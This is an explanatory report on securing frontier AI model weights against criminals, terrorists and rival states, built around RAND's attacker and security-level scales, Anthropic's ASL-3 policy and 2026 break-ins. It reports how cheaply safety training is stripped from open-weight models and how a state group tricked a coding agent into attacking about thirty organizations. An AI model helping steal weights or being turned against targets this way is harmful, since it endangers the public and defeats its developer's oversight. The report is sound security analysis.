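# Keeping AI Model Weights from Terrorists and Criminals, and Denying Rival States a Lead: Two Security Goals Compared

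## What are the two security goals, and how is protection measured?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them through a long series of matrices whose entries are the weights, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is useful. The finished weights are stored in files that can total terabytes, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

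Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly for public safety. Developers and governments worry both that terrorists or criminals could use a stolen model to do serious harm, and that a rival state could use one to gain power or to catch up in AI without doing the work. Keeping out a criminal gang costs much less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so it matters which of these threats a developer is trying to prevent, and whether preventing one also prevents the other.

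### What a thief gains from a copy

Most people use AI models through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users see only their requests and the model's answers. The developer can train the model to refuse requests, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs and close accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organizations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Such monitoring is far from perfect, and the group did get into a few of its targets. A developer can also withdraw a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The company could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched both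 models off for everyone.

None of this works against someone who holds the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organization, writes that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model. Its report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, supplies most of the terms used in this subject.

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to study, because researchers can test them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several such experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar effect with roughly a hundred training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakened the refusals. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body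 that tests models, concluded in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. A thief has the same access to a stolen closed model as these researchers had to an open one, so there is little reason to expect its refusals to be harder to remove. The filters and logs are gone too, since they ran on the developer's servers. The developer also cannot recall the model, because the thief can easily copy the files, and finding one copy does not reveal how many others exist.

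Running a model is also cheap compared with making one. RAND points out that a rival needs the training data, the methods and an enormous amount of computing power to reproduce a frontier model from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a current training programme. A thief with stolen weights needs only hardware and the model's architecture, the plan for how the matrices fit together, to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the files.

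Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' size, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a reasonable stand-in for estimating how much hardware a thief would need to run a stolen model. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A data-centre AI chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's B300, holds about a tenth of that, so two standard servers of eight chips each would hold the whole model and leave room for the working memory that requests use. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that rate, the sixteen chips would cost $480,000 to $800,000. They would draw roughly 25 kilowatts. Storing each weight in half a byte, a common form of compression that slightly reduces quality, would fit the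 model on one server and halve the cost. A thief who rented by the hour would pay far less at the start. RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs for the models of that time was under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word.

These requirements are for one copy, though one copy can handle many requests at once. At sixteen chips per copy, a thief would need nearly all of that 100,000-chip cluster to run 6,000 copies, and very few organizations other than large companies and governments have a cluster that large.

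### Thefts on the public record

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier developer's secret weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international bodies. No developer or government appears to have confirmed such a theft in the year since.

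RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a model close to GPT-4 in performance. In both cases someone outside the developer legitimately held a copy before the leak, so nobody had to break through the developer's security.

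The closest thing to a weight theft in 2026 may be a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group took credentials and account and billing information in an attack that Fireworks discovered on 6 October. Later that month, criminals got in again through a cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and took datasets and "other AI-related data", a phrase broad enough to include a customer's model. However, Greig does not mention weights, and any weights on those machines might not have been a leading developer's.

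Other well-known cases involved chip designs or model abilities rather than weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) recalled that an engineer had walked out of Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of using distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which does not involve taking the weights.

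The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone finds them. A criminal who stole weights might sell them or boast about them, but an intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

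### The goals

One goal is to prevent non-state misuse, meaning serious harm that terrorists, criminals or other non-government groups do with a model. A developer meets this goal if no such group gets a working copy while the model could still help the group do that harm.

The other goal is lead denial, which means stopping a rival state from using theft to catch up or get ahead in AI capability. A lead is how many months one developer or country is ahead of another. Protecting it takes more than protecting weights, because a rival can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, compares the value of the two kinds of theft. A thief can use stolen weights at once, with no further research. A stolen insight is no use by itself, but a state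 with chips and engineers can apply it to every model it builds afterwards.

People often confuse lead denial with preventing state weaponization, in which a government uses a stolen model for cyber operations, weapons work, intelligence or repression. A state can weaponize a stolen model without gaining ground in AI. For example, it might steal a model that is a year behind its own best one but unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, and use it to do great harm to a neighbour's power grid. If it instead steals the world's best model and uses it only for AI research, the lead shrinks even though the state has attacked nobody. This distinction matters for security because a developer who has given up on keeping a lead, or never had one, may still have good reason to keep its model away from a hostile government.

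| | Non-state misuse | Lead denial | State weaponization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves who matter | Terrorists, criminals and insiders, plus anyone who might pass the weights on to them | A rival state's intelligence services and the people they recruit | Any hostile state, including one far behind in AI |
| Copies the harm needs | Possibly one | Thousands, if the copies are to speed up research or run across an economy | From one to thousands, depending on the use |
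| Computing power | A server or two, owned or rented | Large data centres | From a few servers for hacking to data centres for mass surveillance |
| What counts as failure | One dangerous group gets one working copy | The rival closes the gap sooner than it would have without the theft | A government carries out an operation that it could not have managed otherwise |

The bottom row has the largest consequences. For non-state misuse, a single copy in the wrong hands can be a complete failure, and it matters little to the victims whether the thief was the first or the fifth to get the weights. For lead denial, the damage depends on how much time the rival gains. If the rival would have built an equally good model in two months anyway, it gains about two months from the theft, unless the stolen model also speeds up its own research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the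 field, gives both harms as reasons to protect weights: adversaries could erase what may be years of technological advantage, and people could systematically abuse unprotected weights. Either harm can occur without the other, and the agenda treats hardware protection for weights as an answer to both.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

To discuss how much security is enough, developers and policymakers need a way to specify which attackers it should stop. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

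| Class | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, and better hackers who fire at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack tools | Professional hackers working alone, and strong groups on low-priority jobs |
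| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, angry employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and access to communications networks | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
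| OC5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The classes describe operations, and one attacker can run operations in several of them. RAND estimates that a leading intelligence service can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The same service can also send two people on a low-budget attempt. The tenfold rise in budget from OC3 to OC4 understates the difference between them, because an OC4 team has the backing of a government, which a criminal syndicate usually lacks. That government can shield the team from prosecution and tap the networks that carry the target's traffic. The budgets cover only the break-in. Running the model afterwards costs extra, but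 a group that could spend $1 million on the theft could also afford two servers to run it on.

Each class has a matching security level. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, and a modern cloud provider, multifactor authentication and access logs provide most of what a company needs to reach that level. SL2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attacks, mainly by applying ordinary best practice thoroughly, such as keeping the weights on servers and off laptops and having outsiders test the defences. It does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The developer gives fewer people access to the weights, makes even authorized staff work through software that hinders copying, and keeps a second, independent layer of defence in case the outer one fails. SL4 should stop most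 standard operations by leading intelligence services and SL5 most of their top-priority ones, and both require isolation and special hardware that change how a company works. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

RAND says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. No level's definition rules out a successful attack. That is tolerable if a developer faces one attacker, but less so if it faces many. Suppose a good defence leaves each criminal group a one-in-twenty chance of success, and twenty groups try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. These numbers are invented, but RAND notes that its own estimates also concern a single operation and understate the danger when there are many attempts.

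RAND collected those estimates through interviews. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts: fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery to a military takeover of the building. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that secret cases existed.

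Next, the experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND collected the scores, showed the experts the provisional results, held workshops to debate them, and settled on a rough average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores then guided which defences went into each security level. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector, so defences against the eight of 38 vectors that only states can use appear only at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the result by judgement, in further rounds with the experts.

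The scale is organized expert opinion, and it is less reliable at the upper levels, where the experts disagreed more. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details of SL3, but they disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. A claim that a model "needs SL5" therefore relies on the part of the scale where the experts agreed least. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before AI agents were doing much of an intruder's work, and RAND warned that some of them might change substantially.

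RAND itself gives two more cautions. First, the classes are thresholds along a continuum that combines money, skill, numbers and access into one dimension. Thirty people with $3 million fall between OC3 and OC4, and a small gang with a friend on the research team fits the scale badly, which is why OC3 has to account for insiders separately. Second, RAND did not specify which model needs which level. It states in its 2024 report that the levels do not by themselves imply what security is required, and in the follow-up it describes what an organization would probably need if it wanted to protect a given asset against a given class of attacker. RAND leaves that choice of asset and attacker to developers and governments.

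### The common view

A common view uses the table to match each goal to a security level. On this view, terrorists and criminals are in OC3, so about SL3 is enough to prevent non-state misuse. Denying a rival state a lead needs SL5, because that state would treat a leading model's weights as one of its most important targets. The view has some practical appeal because a well-run company can reach SL3, whereas RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A developer who accepted this view could secure a model against terrorists now and against intelligence services later.

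But RAND did not draw this inference from its scale, and it depends on facts that the scale does not contain. Terrorists and criminals must be unable to hire or buy skill above OC3. SL3 must hold against everyone in OC3, including an angry employee with a password. A state that steals the weights must not leak or share them, because SL3 would not have stopped the state, and a gang could then get the weights without breaching the developer's defences. For lead denial, stealing weights must be a large part of how a rival would catch up, because SL5 does not block the other ways. The weights must also stay secret for as long as each goal requires, and a terrorist may still want a model years after it has stopped mattering to the race between states.

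## Would protection against moderately resourced attackers keep weights from terrorists and criminals?

The argument for "yes" is that few groups both want to kill large numbers of people and have the skill to break into well-defended companies. Groups that want mass killing have rarely been good at such break-ins, and most groups that are good at them want money. An attack with a biological weapon would earn them nothing and make them a target for police worldwide. If that is right, anyone who would use a stolen model for mass killing is probably no stronger than OC3, and SL3 should keep them out.

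The argument has a logical gap. Non-state misuse includes serious crime as well as mass killing, and a gang that wants money has an obvious use for a model that is good at finding software flaws. The gang might also sell stolen weights, or threaten to publish them unless the developer pays. If it publishes them, people who do want to kill can download a copy. So SL3 has to stop criminals from stealing the weights, whatever they plan to do with them.

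### What terrorists have managed

RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, alongside world-famous criminal hackers. That seems to overrate the hacking ability of most terrorist groups, whose public record consists largely of defaced websites, hijacked social media accounts and lists of names and addresses. In one of the more serious cases, in 2015, a hacker from Kosovo named Ardit Ferizi broke into an American retailer's server, picked out the details of about 1,300 US military and government staff and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets. Ferizi was a sympathizer who already knew how to hack. A retailer's customer records are also far easier to steal than the weights of a frontier model.

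The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo fits the argument less well. It recruited scientists and engineers, made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. According to a 1995 US Senate staff study, members had entered a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries research centre in Hiroshima a few months before the attack, with the help of a follower who worked there, and copied technical files. In 2000 Japanese police found that companies linked to the cult had written software for several government agencies, including the Defense Agency. Aum wanted to kill many people, and its members' jobs gave it access that an outside hacker would have struggled to get.

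One such group in about thirty years fits the claim that few groups have both the wish and the skill. That is less reassuring if one stolen copy could be enough. The past may also be a poor guide, because terrorists used to have little reason to steal technical secrets that only experts could use. A model that can coach a beginner would be worth more effort to steal.

### What criminals have taken

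Criminals have done much better against technology firms. In early 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, stole data from several of them. In February it took employee credentials and proprietary information from the chipmaker Nvidia, and said it had a terabyte of data. In March it published source code for Samsung's Galaxy phones, then part of the code for Microsoft's Bing search engine and Cortana assistant. RAND lists the Microsoft theft among its examples of severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security. In September 2022 a 17-year-old member, who was on bail and staying in a hotel, broke into Rockstar Games and leaked about 90 clips of its unfinished game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

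Lapsus$ got in largely by buying passwords, impersonating staff to help desks, and advertising openly for employees willing to sell access. Scattered Spider, another loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, works in a similar way. In August 2022, hackers whom researchers have linked to the group sent text messages linking to fake login pages to employees of Twilio, a messaging company, and used the stolen passwords to reach customers' data. In September 2023, the group copied the loyalty-programme database of one casino company, Caesars Entertainment, and disrupted the computers of another, MGM Resorts, for days.

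None of these thefts is known to have included a frontier model's weights, and weights should be easier to guard than source code. Many engineers need to read and edit code, but RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights. Weights are also large, and a larger transfer gives defenders more chance to notice. A model like Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, nearly three times the terabyte that Lapsus$ said it took from Nvidia. But nobody rated these companies on RAND's scale at the time, so their losses are weak evidence about whether SL3 would hold. They are better evidence that a large technology firm with a serious security team can still lose valuable files to teenagers.

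### How RAND's experts rated OC3 attackers

The table gives a few of the scores RAND collected from its experts, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The scores show where criminals come close to intelligence services and where they fall behind. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
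| Tricking employees | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using single zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting in through outside services and equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone to cooperate | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Having zero-days available in quantity | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At least thirteen of the 38 attack vectors score 4 or 5 for OC3. OC3 attackers fall behind better-resourced ones in attacks that need a large standing organization, such as stockpiling zero-days, tapping a phone network or waiting years for a planted employee to rise. But an extremist group does not need to plant an employee if it already has a follower on the staff, as Aum had at Mitsubishi.

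These numbers are less alarming than they look, because they are for a target with only basic security and the most capable attacker in each class. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A 5 for tricking employees therefore means that a good criminal group can very likely get an employee's password or something similar from a company at SL1, not that it can probably steal the weights.

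RAND designed SL3 with the higher scores in mind, and tells developers to assume at this level that attackers have zero-days, inside access or a better knowledge of the system than its builders. Besides limiting access to the weights, a company at SL3 monitors sensitive interactions manually and with automated alarms, sets traps for intruders, and hires an elite outside team to attack it, giving the team access to its designs and code. It also holds its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioners, to the same standard as itself. If a company did all of this well, Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider would need to beat several defences in a row, whereas their known successes often began with one employee's mistake.

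### Where Anthropic drew the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025) includes a version of this argument. It requires a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models with certain dangerous abilities. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic expects to need the next level, ASL-4, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

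The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attacks or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days. RAND's experts thought it quite feasible for the most capable OC3 attackers to find an occasional zero-day. A syndicate that does so is still covered unless it also has a state's resources or backing.

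This allowance for ten groups means that a few non-state attackers are above OC3, which the simple argument doesn't account for. Anthropic justifies both exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons laboratories, which gains little from a model that can coach a science graduate. It is harder to accept for the ten groups, because a gang with excellent hackers and no biologists could gain a lot from the model. The policy doesn't name the ten groups, so outsiders can't check whether any of them might want to cause mass harm.

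Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It also committed to independent testing by well-known specialists. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could provide neither that nor a temporary equivalent, its policy required it to delete the model's weights.

### Insiders and partners

"Internal employees" in that list covers only some employees. In a footnote, Anthropic promises robust controls against insiders without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have standing access or can request temporary access, and anyone a state has compromised. RAND is stricter, since its definition of OC3 gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider. SL3 should therefore stop an angry researcher with access to the weights, while ASL-3, despite its similar name,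 need not.

The footnote also caused a dispute about the companies that run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. A critic argued that managers and executives at those companies could get at the weights and had interests of their own, and that Anthropic had put them out of scope by classing them as sophisticated insiders. The critic guessed that there might be hundreds of such people, or only tens, depending on who had authorized access. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the standard does cover partners' employees with physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. The staff member had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. The staff member added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. The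 critic still doubted that the protection extended to most of the partners' managers and executives.

The exchange leaves unclear how far ASL-3 covers outside partners who legitimately hold a copy of the weights. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with such outsiders, so a standard that is vague about partners would be weakest against a kind of leak that has already happened.

Employees with access can also be working for someone else. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that investigators are exploring whether the engineer, a Saudi national, was trying to steal information for the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the suspicion is right, this would be a state operation carried out by one employee,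 which is outside ASL-3's scope.

### Two break-ins by small teams

Two security startups tested leading developers' security in 2026, and both had some success. One was Hacktron, a small firm in India. By its own account, reported in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), its researchers combined two serious flaws on 25 July and took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three people carried out the attack using Claude, and they told CBS News that it took them less than 72 hours. They also gained access to OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026).

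The other startup, Cathedral, targeted Anthropic. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had founded it a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems, and that it disclosed the results on 26 October. Its AI agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than twelve hours, through flaws in software Anthropic had bought from other companies. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, including some that held business contacts and basic records for some user accounts. It said the agents had not reached customers' conversations,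 Claude's replies, source code or model weights.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much this matters. Yildirim reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and didn't disclose everything it had done. In its draft report, Cathedral calls the weakness of ordinary business software "a wake-up call for every company in America". Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

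Outsiders mostly took the findings seriously. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, the Post showed the draft to Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem that is hard for every company that connects outside applications to its systems, and that Anthropic could have handled it better. A senior US official, who asked not to be named, was alarmed that a few young people with a new company had managed it and thought foreign rivals might not be far behind. Cathedral has a commercial interest in that reaction, since it sells AI security tools to the government and businesses and has contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic has an interest in protecting its reputation.

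The result is mixed for weights. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are some evidence that the company protects its core systems better than its sales tools, but they lasted only days, and an OC3 attack may last months. Cathedral also says that it held back once inside, which a criminal group would not do. Pay records and internal messages would help such a group decide whom to bribe and how to pass for a colleague, both of which worked for Lapsus$. Under RAND's SL3, suppliers should be as secure as the company itself, so meeting SL3 should close this gap. ASL-3 is less clear on this point, because its supply-chain section covers the systems and software used to develop models.

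Both break-ins are hard to place on RAND's scale. Three people working for three days would count as OC1 or OC2 by hours worked. But AI did part of the work, and RAND defines its categories by people, months and dollars. If a small team with a good model can do what used to take ten professionals several months, more groups belong in OC3 than the past record of terrorist hacking would suggest.

### What "yes" depends on

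A developer that actually met SL3, including for insiders and partners, would probably keep its weights from nearly all terrorists and criminals who relied on their own abilities. But some groups don't rely on their own abilities. Islamic State got its list of targets from a hacker it had not trained, and the ten groups in Anthropic's policy have a state's resources or backing. A group with money but no hackers is weak only if it can't hire hackers or buy their tools. A state could also steal the weights and pass them on to terrorists or criminals.

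## Can terrorists and criminals rent or buy the intrusion skill of a state?

Terrorists and criminals can buy parts of a state's intrusion skill. Sellers offer break-ins for hire, stolen logins and hacking tools, some of which are as good as those that intelligence services use. The richest criminals can afford them. In 2024 an unnamed company paid a gang called Dark Angels a $75 million ransom, enough for seven operations at the $10 million ceiling that RAND sets for OC4. The main limits on such a gang are what sellers offer and whom they will serve.

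### What is for sale

The prices below come from court testimony, an indictment, sellers' advertisements and researchers who contacted sellers or tracked their listings. Most of the prices are several years old.

| Product | Usual buyers | Example of a price | Non-state clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to order (hack-for-hire) | Private investigators, companies, people in lawsuits | $100 to $500 for one email account, at the cheap end (2019) | Yes, they are the main market |
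| Commercial spyware | Police forces and intelligence services | $7 million to spy on 15 phones at once (2018 to 2020) | No confirmed direct sale by NSO Group, the best-known seller |
| Zero-days | Governments and spyware companies | Up to $20 million offered for a way into a phone (2023) | Uncertain |
| Access to breached networks | Ransomware gangs | $1,000 for the median listing (2020 to 2021) | Yes, nearly all |
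| State contractors' services | Police and intelligence bureaus | $10,000 to $75,000 for one email account | Few on record |

Hack-for-hire firms mostly work for people who want an edge in a lawsuit or business dispute. Two of the best known operated from Delhi. In 2020 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked BellTroX to attacks on thousands of people and hundreds of institutions, including hedge funds, journalists and climate campaigners. Reuters reported in 2023 that an older firm, Appin, had hacked for private investigators and government bodies. Appin's co-founder has denied any part in illegal hacking. Fraud is common among the cheaper services. For a study published in 2019, Ariana Mirian and colleagues approached 27 services that advertised break-ins to email accounts, and only five attempted one.

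NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that gives a customer control of a target's phone. The company says it sells only to vetted government agencies. But staff at those agencies can be corrupt, and in 2020 a senior US Drug Enforcement Administration official told reporters that Mexican officials had helped drug cartels obtain spyware.

The trade in zero-days is harder to observe. One broker, Operation Zero of St Petersburg, came to light through an American criminal case. According to *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, a February 2026 US Treasury press release reposted on a security forum by the user digicat, the company bought at least eight hacking tools that Peter Williams had stolen from his employer, an American firm that had made them only for the US government and its allies. Operation Zero then sold them to at least one unauthorized user. SecurityWeek's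 *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that Williams received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 a tool. At that price, an OC3 group, with up to $1 million for a whole operation, could buy several tools, though a broker would charge more than it had paid.

It is unclear whether Operation Zero would have sold to such a group. It said it sold only to customers from non-NATO countries, which does not rule out criminals in those countries. A suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang had also worked with it. SecurityWeek reports that customers used its tools in ransomware attacks, but the Treasury said only that customers could use them that way.

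Access brokers sell logins or other footholds in companies they have already breached. In 2021, hackers told the news site Vice that they had got into the games company Electronic Arts with a stolen login that cost them $10. They took 780 gigabytes of data, including a football game's source code. But brokers sell whatever they happen to have, so a buyer who wants access to a particular AI developer may wait a long time for a listing, and would then have only a first foothold.

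State contractors are private companies that hack for governments. Internal files from one, the Chinese company i-Soon, leaked in February 2024. US prosecutors later said that it had worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries. It sometimes stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy it. There is little sign that it had private clients, but some contractors do earn money on the side. In 2020 US prosecutors accused hackers at another Chinese firm, Chengdu 404, of stealing from video game companies for their own profit.

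### How close the best products come

NSO's work is the strongest evidence that a private company can match a state. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, analysed an NSO exploit that could take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. The Citizen Lab had caught it in use against a Saudi activist. They judged it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and thought NSO had abilities rivalling those that people had believed only a handful of states possessed.

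The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reached a similar view of the wider market in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the NCSC had found mercenary hackers offering products on a par with those of government hacking groups. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services* adds "in some cases", an important qualifier because most hack-for-hire work falls far below that standard.

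On RAND's scale, the best spyware is at least OC4 engineering, but buying it does not make someone an OC4 attacker. A phone is also much easier to build an attack for than an AI developer's data centre. Millions of people carry nearly identical phones, so a spyware company can buy one, practise on it for a year, and recover the cost from dozens of customers. A developer's cluster is one of a kind. A thief has to learn how it works, get from the office network to the machines that hold the weights, and copy terabytes without setting off an alarm. Spyware on an engineer's phone might yield a password or blackmail material, and a hired hacker might get into the engineer's mailbox. Either would help a thief get started, but at SL3 several defences should still stand between that engineer's account and a copy of the weights.

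Criminals also tend to get the best tools late. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in 2025. A customer of a surveillance company had it in February, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it by the summer, and by the end of the year a profit-driven group in China was using it to steal cryptocurrency from visitors to fake financial websites. Google does not know how the kit passed between them, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The phone security firm iVerify, quoted in SecurityWeek, calls the kit nation-state grade.

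However, the newest iPhone software the kit could break into dated from December 2023, and in January 2024 Apple fixed the flaw the kit used against that version. The criminals were therefore attacking people who had not updated their phones for nearly two years. Tools that old pose little risk to a developer that installs updates within days, though a buyer who could afford new ones would still be a threat.

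### What money does not buy

Money can buy an insider. Williams, an executive at a firm that made hacking tools for governments, betrayed it for $1.3 million. Planting an agent on the staff is much harder. RAND's experts thought it barely feasible for OC3 attackers, and no hack-for-hire firm is known to offer it.

Criminals can buy some supply-chain access, since they regularly reach companies through their software suppliers. But tampering with hardware before delivery, or tapping the networks that carry a company's traffic, usually requires a government's cooperation. A gang could hire armed men to raid a data centre, but they would have to find the right machines and then evade the police.

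Protection from the law may be the largest difference between hackers who work for a state and those who work for private clients. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees but could not reach them in China. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, earned more than $4.8 million in about five years by arranging hacking for private clients. US agents arrested him when he travelled to the United States in 2019, and a court sentenced him to 80 months in prison. A hired hacker has to think about which countries are safe to visit, and stealing frontier weights would attract far more attention than hacking the mailboxes in Azari's case.

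That also limits how patient a private client can be. The Russian intelligence officers who tampered with software from the American company SolarWinds had been inside its systems for more than a year when they were discovered in December 2020. A private client can pay for a campaign of that length, as some of Azari's clients did, but each extra month gives the hackers another chance to be caught or to betray the client.

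Terrorists face a further difficulty because most sellers do not want them as customers. After the DarkSide gang's ransomware led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, the gang announced that it only wanted to make money and would check its partners' targets in future. Several criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware to avoid police attention. Sellers who feared a manhunt over a pipeline shutdown would presumably fear one over a biological attack even more.

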